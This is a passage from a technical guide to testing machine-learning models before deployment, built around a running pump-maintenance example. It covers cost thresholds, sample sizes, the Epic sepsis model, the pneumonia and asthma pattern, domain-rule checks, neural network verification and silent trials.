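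Van Calster and colleagues evaluate a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Their 10 per cent threshold treats one missed cancer as being as bad as nine unnecessary advanced operations. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, using the model would have spared 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation and missed 20 cancers. Those missed cancers offset 180 of the spared operations, leaving a net gain of 116 spared operations. The model's net benefit is 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. The model is useful, but the gain is smaller than its 79 per cent accuracy might suggest.

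### When people disagree about the costs

The plant's managers may be able to judge the candidate even if they never agree that a missed failure costs 100 units. The candidate catches two more failures a month than present practice and makes about 20 more needless removals, so it is cheaper whenever a missed failure costs more than about 10 needless removals. A production manager who puts the cost of a missed failure at 60 units and a safety manager who puts it at 300 should both vote for the candidate, because these costs equal 30 and 150 needless removals. They would want different thresholds, though, of about 3 per cent and 0.7 per cent.

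The board can run a simple sensitivity analysis by picking the lowest and highest risk thresholds that a reasonable person might defend, then checking whether its decision changes anywhere between them. If it doesn't, the board doesn't need to agree on an exact threshold. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent, and the model had a higher net benefit than either treating everyone or treating no one across that range.

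The choice of threshold range can reverse the result. Doctors can offer tamoxifen to women with a high risk of breast cancer, but authorities disagree about how high the risk must be, with suggested thresholds of 1.66, 2 and 3 per cent. Flores and colleagues compared four models for predicting this risk, one of which they had trained with an internal threshold of 2 per cent. They first used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The specially trained model scored 0.0415 and the other three about 0.0263, so it looked clearly worst. But the Brier score is equivalent to averaging the loss over every threshold from 0 to 100 per cent, including thresholds such as 90 per cent that no doctor would use for this drug.

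They then averaged the loss only over thresholds from 1.66 to 3 per cent. The calculation moves any prediction outside this range to the nearest end of it, so a predicted risk of 40 per cent counts as 3 per cent. This makes sense because both predictions lead to the same decision at every threshold in the range. On this measure the specially trained model was the best of the four, and moderate changes to the range did not alter the ranking. This is only one data set, but it shows how a board could reject the right model by using a general-purpose score.

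Some harms are too uncertain to estimate even as a range. Needless removals might wear down the mechanics' patience, for example. The board can still ask how large such a harm would have to be to change its decision. The candidate saves 160 units a month, so the board should refuse it only if it believes the harm exceeds that saving.

### How many failures the test needs

One month of records contains only 20 failures. If the candidate catches 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80 per cent, but some of that may be luck. A model that catches only 60 per cent of failures in the long run would catch at least 16 out of 20 about one time in twenty, so the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the candidate's sensitivity is about 60 per cent. At that sensitivity it would miss eight failures a month and cost 998 units, so a one-month test can't show that it is better than present practice.

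If the candidate catches 160 of 200 failures, the lower bound on its detection rate is about 75 per cent. Even at that rate it would cost about 700 units, so it passes. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate matters less because ten months of records contain nearly 20,000 healthy cases, enough to measure it precisely.

A good candidate can also fail the test by chance. If its true sensitivity is 80 per cent, a test with 60 failures has less than an even chance of showing that it exceeds 70 per cent. With about 120 failures, the chance rises to about four in five. This is consistent with an early rule of thumb, reported by Van Calster and colleagues, that a test should include at least 100 to 200 events. More specific calculations now exist for some kinds of model.

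The plant has enough data to hold back the last ten months for the test. Its five years of records contain about 1,200 failures, so this would remove only a sixth of the data, or about 200 failures, from training. But those 200 failures may provide less evidence than 200 unrelated failures would. If a bad batch of seals caused 40 of them, those 40 mostly test the system on the same problem.

The plant should score present practice on the same ten months, because the 70 per cent figure for present practice is also an estimate. The testers can then count the failures that one method caught and the other missed. A pump removed in time never fails, so the records need to include what the mechanics found when they opened it. If they removed it just before it would have failed, it has to count as a failure caught.

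Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Implementing requirements using ML* that test data can also include cases chosen to check a particular point. For the pumps, these might be failures during a heatwave or just after a repair. The testers should report these cases separately, since adding them to the ordinary months would distort the estimated monthly cost. They should also keep the developers away from the test results as far as possible, because a developer who sees them can tune the next candidate to the same records.

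### Harms that should not be traded against cost

Some of the pumps carry fluid hot enough to scald a worker. If the plant priced an injury at 5,000 units, a candidate that caused one more injury than another but avoided 2,501 more needless removals would have the lower operational loss. Most people would find that trade unacceptable, and the law may forbid it. The plant can instead set a hard limit, a condition that the candidate must meet however much money it saves.

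Van Calster and colleagues object to setting a minimum sensitivity, a common kind of hard limit. Finding at least 90 per cent of cancers, for example, might require a few extra operations in one hospital and hundreds in another. The minimum therefore implies a different trade-off between missed cancers and extra operations in each hospital, and nobody chose those trade-offs. The objection is strong when both errors harm the same patients, but weaker for the hot pumps, where the worker suffers the injury and the plant keeps the savings.

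A test can rarely show that the candidate meets such a limit. If the plant has 50 hot pumps that fail at the same rate as the others, ten months of records will contain about five of their failures. The candidate may catch all five, but a model that catches only 55 per cent of such failures would also do so about one time in twenty.

The "rule of three" gives an approximate upper limit on the probability of an event that never occurred in the test. If an event has probability q in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n. After n trials without the event, the plant can be 95 per cent confident only that the probability is below about 3/n.

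Even if nobody was scalded in the ten test months, the true rate could still be as high as three scaldings in ten months. To show that scaldings happen less than once in ten years, the plant would need 30 years without a scalding. A company with 30 similar plants could collect that much evidence in a year. If a disaster must not happen more than once in 1,000 years, the same company would need a century to show it.

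A performance test can reveal a terrible system, but it can't show that a system is safe enough when the catastrophes in question are very rare. Ashmore and colleagues say that the wider system has to tolerate an occasional wrong output from the model. The plant could inspect the hot pumps on a fixed schedule whatever the model recommends, or put guards around them so that a failing pump can't injure anyone. Either would protect workers better than a stricter pass mark, because nobody has enough data to test whether a system meets it.

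### Training on the operational loss

So far the plant has used the operational loss only to test a finished model, but developers can also use it in training. In cost-sensitive learning, a missed failure would count 50 times as much as a needless removal. Decision-focused learning goes further by computing, during training, which decisions the model's predictions would lead to and adjusting the parameters to reduce the operational loss from those decisions. The usual alternative is to first train the model to predict accurately and then use its predictions to make decisions.

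The two approaches differ because some prediction errors don't change the decision. If the model estimates a pump's risk at 30 per cent when it is really 60, the mechanics will remove the pump anyway. If it estimates 1 per cent when the risk is really 3, they will leave in place a pump that they should remove. Ordinary training may adjust the model heavily to correct the first error, even though only the second costs the plant money. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, warns that better predictions do not, in general, lead to better decisions.

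The best field evidence comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of the women gradually stop listening. A live call from a health worker can bring them back, but there are too few workers to call everyone. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes a randomised trial with three groups. In two of them, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks. A decision-focused model chose whom to call in one group, and a two-stage model chose in the other. The third group got only the automated messages.

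By the end of the study, the third group had accumulated 1,765 weekly drops in engagement. The decision-focused model prevented 560 drops and the two-stage model prevented 181. The groups assigned to the two models received the same number of calls, so the difference came from better choices about whom to call.

Listening to a message is only a proxy for better health. A later study compared women who received calls under the decision-focused system with similar women who did not. Those who received calls were more likely to be taking calcium tablets and to know their baby's birth weight. *Decisions and Deployment* also describes an improvement in the use of iron tablets as significant, although its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The study had no two-stage group, so it is stronger evidence for the calls than for the training method.

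In decision-focused training, a small change to the parameters often moves no pump across the threshold, so the operational loss stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust them. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) addresses this by mixing in the ordinary prediction loss. Other methods estimate the direction, but *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) notes that these estimates can be noisy enough to make training fluctuate, and that the model is more likely to memorise chance details of its training data.

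If the plant underestimates the cost of a missed failure, a model trained on that estimate will miss too many failures and still pass a test that uses the same estimate. Ordinary training does not use cost estimates, so the plant can correct a wrong one later by moving the threshold.

The research review in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) concludes that decision-focused learning is valuable when good predictions don't lead to good decisions. This seems more likely when decisions compete for limited capacity, as ARMMAN's calls do. The pump plant can usually decide about each pump separately, so it should probably start with an ordinary, well-calibrated model and a 2 per cent threshold. If its developers also build a decision-focused candidate, comparing the two on the held-out months will show which is cheaper.

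### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

All of this assumes that the records show what really happened. They did not in a well-documented case involving sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US health-records company, released a model that regularly scored hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

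In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of only 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for nearly one in five of all patients. Of the patients with alerts, 12 per cent had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight of them to find one case.

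Eight evaluations per case might be worthwhile if each took a few minutes and sometimes saved a life. The bigger problem was that clinicians had often found the case already. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. An operational loss that credits every correct alert would overstate the model's value, because an alert is useful only if it changes what people do.

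The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified patients with sepsis by billing codes, although hospitals bill differently. It also timed the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, even when they did so late, and could not learn from cases they missed. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

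The pump plant could easily make the same mistake. If its records count a pump as failed whenever a mechanic opens a repair order, the model will learn to predict repair orders. The plant should define failure as a physical event, such as a loss of pressure.

Later evaluations of the first version also found poor performance. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues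 (2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, well below the range that Epic had reported.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The second version beat the first at every site, and its AUROCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. Even so, hospitals would have to handle about 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

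The definition of sepsis still affects the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits and scored it against three standard definitions. For the same model and patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. A hospital could pass or fail the model by choosing a definition after seeing the results, so it should set the definition at the same time as the pass mark.

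A hospital also cannot simply borrow another hospital's threshold. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

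## Checking decisions against domain knowledge

The sepsis model learned from records that misstated when patients fell ill, but a model can also learn something dangerous from correct records. In the best-known example, from the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They planned to treat low-risk patients as outpatients, according to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

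Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they beat logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each patient characteristic, by about 0.02 in AUROC. The researchers had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, and one of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics tended to reach hospital sooner, and doctors treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. Sending them home because a model predicted low risk would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

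A performance test on the hospitals' records could not have revealed this. The asthmatics in the test records had received the same care as those in the training records, so predicting low risk for them was correct and improved a model's score. People found the problem only because they could read the rule and see that it made no medical sense. Caruana (2017) reasons that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and asks what other bad patterns it might have learned that the rule-based model missed. The researchers decided the network was too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

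A later, more readable model of the same problem also linked chest pain, heart disease and obstructed airways to lower risk. Caruana (2022) points out that the model suits a health insurer, which only needs to predict deaths under existing care, but must be repaired before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The same error could occur at the pump plant. Suppose mechanics check the hot pumps every week because a failure could scald someone. Those pumps rarely fail, so the model learns to predict a lower risk of failure when the fluid is hotter. If the plant then drops the weekly checks and relies on the model, the hot pumps will start to fail. A knowledge check could catch the error before anyone is hurt, provided somebody has written down that hotter fluid doesn't protect a pump.

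### What the knowledge base contains

The plant's knowledge base might contain five kinds of entry.

| Kind of knowledge | Example for the pumps | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | A monthly removal list contains between 60 and 250 pumps | Advisory |
| Conditional rule | If a bearing is hotter than 120 degrees, its pump is on the list | Inviolable |
| Monotonic relation | With all else equal, more vibration never lowers the predicted risk or takes a pump off the list | Advisory, with at most 1 per cent of listed pumps coming off |
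| Conservation law | If the meters show 5 per cent more fluid leaving a pump than entering it, the system makes no prediction and asks for a meter check | Inviolable |
| Worked case | A described pump that four mechanics, judging separately, all chose to remove | Advisory, with at least 38 of 40 cases correct |

The conservation law applies to the pump model's inputs, because the model doesn't predict flows. The plant can use the law to detect when a meter must be wrong. If a model predicts physical quantities, such as power flows in an electricity grid, the same kind of law can apply to its outputs.

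Worked cases look like test records, but experts agree on the answers instead of taking them from what happened later. These cases are most useful for situations that the records hardly cover, such as restarting a pump after a flood.

Passing these checks doesn't make a model accurate. For example, a pump model that gave every pump the same risk would satisfy the vibration rule. In *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) want developers of models for underground carbon storage to declare conservation laws, bounds and monotonic relations, and to report violations as alarms. They also warn that a model can obey conservation laws and still give badly calibrated forecasts when conditions change.

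### Getting the rules written down

Most organisations have this knowledge but haven't recorded it. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who work on live learned systems in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. Teams in only two of the seven sessions had written domain knowledge as rules that a computer could check. These were mostly simple ranges, such as a customer's age being between 0 and 120, or about 5 per cent of predictions being positive. In five sessions, the criteria for a correct output existed at least partly in people's heads. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." Seven sessions can't show how common this is across industries, but it is a bad sign that even banks were relying on somebody to notice errors and complain.

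Some teams also wanted to write conditional rules and scenarios, but they found it hard to get the knowledge out of people and to decide which parts were worth formalising. Asking about particular cases probably helps. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, the developers asked maintenance engineers for a rule whenever the engineers found a wrong prediction. The engineers answered in ordinary language, and the developers translated each answer by hand into a function that returns a probability of malfunction. A value of 0.5 means that the rule gives no indication either way.

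The developers then decided whether to use a rule at other organisations by checking whether it improved predictions on those organisations' past records. This makes sense for improving a model's predictions, but it would be a bad way to choose rules for a knowledge check. A rule that asthma never lowers the risk of death would have made predictions on the pneumonia records worse, so this test would have discarded the most important rule.

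The plant can also take rules from manuals, and a language model can speed this up. Menke and colleagues would require every constraint extracted this way to link to its source passage and a person to verify it before it is used.

Next, somebody has to make each rule precise enough to test. "More vibration is worse" becomes

$$v' > v \;\Rightarrow\; r(v', x) \ge r(v, x)$$

where r is the predicted risk, v and v′ are two vibration readings, and x stands for all the pump's other readings, which stay the same. The rule also needs a scope, such as pumps that are running, with vibration between 0 and 20 millimetres per second.

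People may disagree about what counts as correct. Leest and colleagues found data scientists who judged predictions by whether they matched the true frequencies, and business staff who judged them by whether they produced the desired number of actions. At the plant, a data scientist might defend a list of 165 pumps that the workshop manager considers absurd. The knowledge base should contain facts about pumps, and the workshop's capacity should be listed in the operational requirements.

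Finally, the experts classify each rule as inviolable or advisory. A single confirmed violation of an inviolable rule stops the candidate, however well it performs otherwise. Before the test begins, the experts also set the highest violation rate they will accept for each advisory rule.

### Running the check

The testers need inputs that could expose a violation. For the vibration rule, they can take the 20,000 monthly records from the ten test months and raise the vibration in each by 10, 20 and 30 per cent, which gives 60,000 comparisons. This keeps the inputs realistic but covers only pumps much like those in the records. Random values from the allowed ranges cover more cases but include impossible combinations, such as a pump that vibrates strongly while switched off. It is best to use both methods and report their results separately. The testers can also search for violations directly,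 starting from an input for which the system nearly breaks a rule and changing it in small steps that bring the system closer to breaking it.

Suppose the predicted risk falls in 1,200 of the 60,000 comparisons, or 2 per cent. Most of these falls don't change the decision. If the risk drops from 40 per cent to 38, the pump stays on the list. In 90 comparisons, however, the risk drops below the 2 per cent threshold, so extra vibration takes the pump off the list. These are only 0.15 per cent of all the comparisons, but the violation rate should be calculated from listed pumps alone, because only they can come off the list. The candidate lists 115 pumps a month, which gives 3,450 comparisons over ten months and a violation rate of 2.6 per cent, above the 1 per cent limit.

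The testers then work out what caused each violation, which could be a fault in the data, the model or the rule. The 90 might divide like this:

- In 60 cases the data are at fault. Mechanics used to remove any pump that shook badly, and the plant recorded these pumps as not having failed. The model learned that very strong vibration is safe, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma is.
- In 25 cases the model is at fault. They all involve one make of pump with few records, and the model has fitted their chance details.
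- In 5 cases the rule is at fault. These are standby pumps, which can seize if nobody runs them. A little more vibration shows that somebody has been running the pump, so it really does mean a lower risk.

The plant corrects the records, retrains the model and exempts standby pumps from the rule. It then runs the whole check again, because the retrained model is a new candidate.

### Proving a rule for every input

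Sampling can miss a violation. If none of the 3,450 comparisons had shown a violation, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 1 in 1,150, but only for pumps like those in the sample. A formal verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the rule holds for every input in a region, including values between the samples.

A tiny network shows how this works. It takes a vibration reading v between 0 and 10 and computes a risk score in two steps:

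$$a = \max(0,\, v-2), \quad b = \max(0,\, v-6), \quad \text{score} = 2a - 3b$$

Tests at vibrations of 1, 3 and 5 give scores of 0, 2 and 6, so the rule seems to hold. The verifier instead divides the range of vibrations by which of the two nodes, a and b, are on, meaning above zero. Below 2, both are off and the score is flat. Between 2 and 6, only a is on and the score rises by 2 per unit of vibration. Above 6, both are on and the score falls by 1 per unit. The verifier therefore proves the rule for vibrations up to 6 and finds a counterexample above that, since a vibration of 7 scores 7 and a vibration of 8 scores 6.

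Larger networks of this type also consist of straight pieces, but there can be far too many to list. With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns. Verifiers avoid checking them all by calculating the highest and lowest value each node can reach in the region. Many nodes are always on or always off there, so the program splits the problem into cases only for the others. Verification can still take a very long time, because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

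#### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

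Testers had put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that this was not enough for the networks, because they could still fail in cases between those simulated. They wrote ten rules and a verifier to check them. Under one rule, a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They proved that 42 of the networks follow this rule, using about eight hours of computing. Checking a rule about distant, slower aircraft took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

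Such a proof covers all of the infinitely many situations in the stated ranges, which no amount of simulation could do. It doesn't show that the advised turn avoids a collision or that the sensors are correct. It also applies to only one network. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) describes another verifier, which found that two ACAS Xu networks break the rule about aircraft directly ahead. They must be among the three that Katz and colleagues had not tested for it. The pump plant would also need a new proof after every retraining, because retraining changes the network.

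When a rule failed, Katz and colleagues also had to decide whether the rule or the network was at fault. One rule was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They found that 35 networks broke it, but the fault was in the rule. The networks' behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because they are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. In another case, a network was at fault because its advice disagreed with the original table, and the plan was to retrain it.

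#### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and their developers compare them in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows its results on some of these problems.

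| Networks | Parameters | Rule proved | Rule broken | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Settings for an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of just under two minutes per problem. The component-life networks are the closest to the pump model, since they use sensor readings to predict how long a part will last. Their rules include monotonic relations and conditional rules, and seven tools solved all the problems for these networks. The tools could probably check a neural network for the pumps too. The grid problems include a conservation law, which requires the power at each junction to balance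 within a tolerance.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The large image classifier has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but its rules cover only slightly altered versions of particular images, and the transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. The monotonic relations in the component-life set are also local, since each covers shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from one recorded case. Proving the vibration rule for every possible pump is much harder, because a verifier has to compare two copies of the network over the whole range of inputs.

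Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by feeding it to the model, but a claim that none exists is harder to confirm. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Until then, the plant should run two verifiers from different teams on its inviolable rules. Good verifiers are getting easier to build. Two people built Vibecheck in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool, and it came second with no wrong answers.

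### Building the rules in

Developers can make a candidate obey a rule instead of testing whether it does, for example by choosing a model whose structure rules out violations. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a model of jet-engine wear that calculates damage as a running total, so the estimate can't fall as the engine ages. This holds only under stated conditions, and the developers ran no verifier, so they don't claim to have proved it. They argue that it could be proved, which would be much harder for an unconstrained network with a million parameters.

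A second way is to add a penalty to the loss function:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{prediction error} + \eta \times \text{rule violations}$$

The number η sets how heavily a violation is penalized relative to a prediction error. *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes* (2024) tests values from 0.1 to 4 for a model that predicts the remaining life of machines. The rule is that remaining life should fall over time. A stronger penalty made predictions more consistent with the rule but less accurate, especially for machines with a long remaining life. The paper suggests a value of about 0.5 as a compromise. A penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them, so it is a poor choice for a rule that must never be broken.

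A third way is to leave the model unchanged and put a filter after it. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for engineering and space operations in which learned models propose actions and a separate rules engine checks each important one against hard limits before it happens. A good score on other measures does not exempt an action from these limits. At the plant, a few lines of code could add every pump with a bearing above 120 degrees to the list, whatever the model predicts. A filter works well for rules about a single decision, but it is awkward for the vibration rule, which compares two versions of the same pump. The plant should also count how often the filter overrules the model, because a model that is overruled 40 times a month is bad, even if the filter hides its errors.

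If the model is readable, developers can edit it by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for such edits and applies it to a pneumonia model whose predicted risk of death jumped by almost 5 per cent between the ages of 86 and 87. The researchers smoothed out the jump and removed the reduction in predicted risk for patients with asthma. They call the asthma edit conservative, since the model should arguably assign asthmatics a higher risk than other patients, and they note that finding the true effect of age would take causal research. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests fixing the data instead. If the records included how intensively doctors treated each patient, a retrained model would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk.

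The pump plant should probably use a filter for the conditional rules that must never be broken, and a monotonic model for vibration if the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly. The plant still has to test the finished system, because the code for a filter or a constraint can contain bugs.

#### Why a rule counts for less the second time

Passing a test on a domain rule is weaker evidence if developers trained the model to satisfy that rule, much as a good score on training records is weaker evidence than one on new records. The training penalty reduced violations at particular inputs, and the model may still break the rule elsewhere. A pass also reveals less about everything else the model has learned. If a model trained without the vibration rule satisfies it anyway, the data and the mechanics independently support the same conclusion, which is some reason to trust both. If developers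 trained the model to satisfy the rule, a pass mainly shows that the training worked. And if the rule is wrong, the test won't detect the model's error because it relies on the same rule.

A formal proof covers every input in the region, however the developers trained the model, so it avoids the first problem but not the other two. The plant can deal with those by withholding some knowledge from the developers, just as it withholds test records. It might build in the inviolable rules, because making the model obey them matters more than keeping them as test evidence, and withhold most of the worked cases and some advisory rules.

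### When the knowledge is wrong

A model may break a rule because the rule is wrong. This can happen even when capable engineers write the rules, as with the ACAS Xu rule that 35 networks broke for acceptable reasons. If the plant refuses every candidate that contradicts its mechanics' beliefs, it will never learn anything new to them from its data. Rules also go out of date. A temperature limit written for rubber seals may make no sense after the plant switches to ceramic ones.

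This is a good reason to keep the list of inviolable rules short. It is a weaker objection to the check as a whole, because breaking an advisory rule too often triggers an investigation rather than an automatic refusal. The cost of an investigation is usually modest. The candidate in the earlier example would save 160 units a month compared with present practice, so a two-month delay would cost 320 units, about as much as three missed failures. The plant can afford that to find out whether its model has learned to treat hot pumps as safe.

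The experts can also test their rules. If the records show that pumps with bearings above 120 degrees rarely fail, the limit may be too low. But if mechanics have always removed such pumps early, the records don't show how many would have failed if left running. The plant could find out by leaving a few running under close watch. Hospitals could not do the same with asthmatics, and Caruana notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical. When an experiment would endanger people, the rule should stand unless there is other strong evidence against it.

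Developers should not change the rules themselves, because a team whose candidate has just failed has a motive to find fault with the rule. Each rule should have a recorded reason, source and review date, and a named owner among the experts, who should explain any amendment in writing. The testers should then apply the amended rule to the approved version as well as the candidate. If the approved version now fails, dealing with that failure is more urgent than the update.

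Incomplete knowledge is harder to deal with, because a missing rule never causes a refusal that would prompt someone to investigate. The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma pattern because they happened to have trained a readable model, and they couldn't know what else the neural network had learned. The plant can add a rule each time live use reveals a fault that the check missed, but it can't write rules for faults that nobody has thought of. Experts have to look for those by examining the model's behaviour directly.

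## Running the system silently beside the existing operation

The performance test and the knowledge check both use stored records, which are usually tidier than a live system's inputs. By the time a month of pump readings is archived, the late ones have arrived and somebody may have corrected the wrong ones. On the morning the workshop needs its removal list, 150 pumps might have no vibration reading. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial, similarly argues that validating a hospital model on past records doesn't show whether its inputs are available at the point of care.

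A silent trial tests this because the candidate runs on live inputs while the operation carries on as before. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for it, including "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial".

### Faults that stored records hide

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that researchers at a Toronto children's hospital built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial in 2020. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

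The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs. When the team saved the live images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The original test could not have exposed this fault because its images were also JPEGs.

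The team had used these cases to find the fix, so they retrained the model on both sets of images and tested it on 711 new kidneys in a second silent trial, where the AUROC was 0.91.

A change in the mix of cases usually does less damage but is harder to repair. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which outpatients will miss MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. Its AUROC was 0.65 on stored data and 0.61 in a 13-month silent trial covering 5,882 appointments. The researchers attribute part of the fall to changes in the appointments. Prostate scans, for example, made up 2 to 3 per cent of appointments in the training years and 5 per cent during the trial. The stored-data figure was probably also too high, because the developers picked their test appointments at random from the training years instead of holding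 back the latest ones.

### The procedure

No standard procedure exists yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025 and found no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the true condition of the patients on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that an international project, CANAIRI, is writing guidelines. Until something similar exists for industry, the pump plant could proceed like this:

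1. Freeze the candidate, including its threshold, the code that prepares its inputs and any filter that enforces hard rules. If the developers change any of these, the trial starts again.
2. Connect the candidate to the live sensors and databases, and run it when the workshop would need the list. Readings that arrive later don't count.
3. Hide the list from the mechanics and their planners.
4. Record the list exactly as the mechanics would have received it, along with the inputs, the missing values and the running time.
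5. Wait a month for the outcomes. Mechanics write down what they find in each pump they open, without knowing whether the candidate chose it.
6. Compute the operational loss and compare it with the pass mark.

The fourth step matters because the software around a model can change what people see. Many hospitals temporarily mute repeated sepsis alerts so that staff don't tire of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's model and found that its AUROC fell to 0.53 once the calculation included muting. Early false alarms had probably silenced useful later alerts.

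The plant should also check calibration at the last step, because its 2 per cent threshold depends on it. *Validation is not enough* describes two clinical systems that still ranked patients about as well as in validation after their risk estimates had drifted.

Without a pass mark, people can disagree about whether a result is good. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model that predicts whether children with heart disease will have a short or long stay was 88 per cent accurate on test data and 78 per cent accurate in a six-month silent trial on 1,052 admissions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) calls the two results consistent, but the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12 to 22 per cent. An accuracy of 78 per cent may still be good enough for planning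 beds.

### Length and stopping rules

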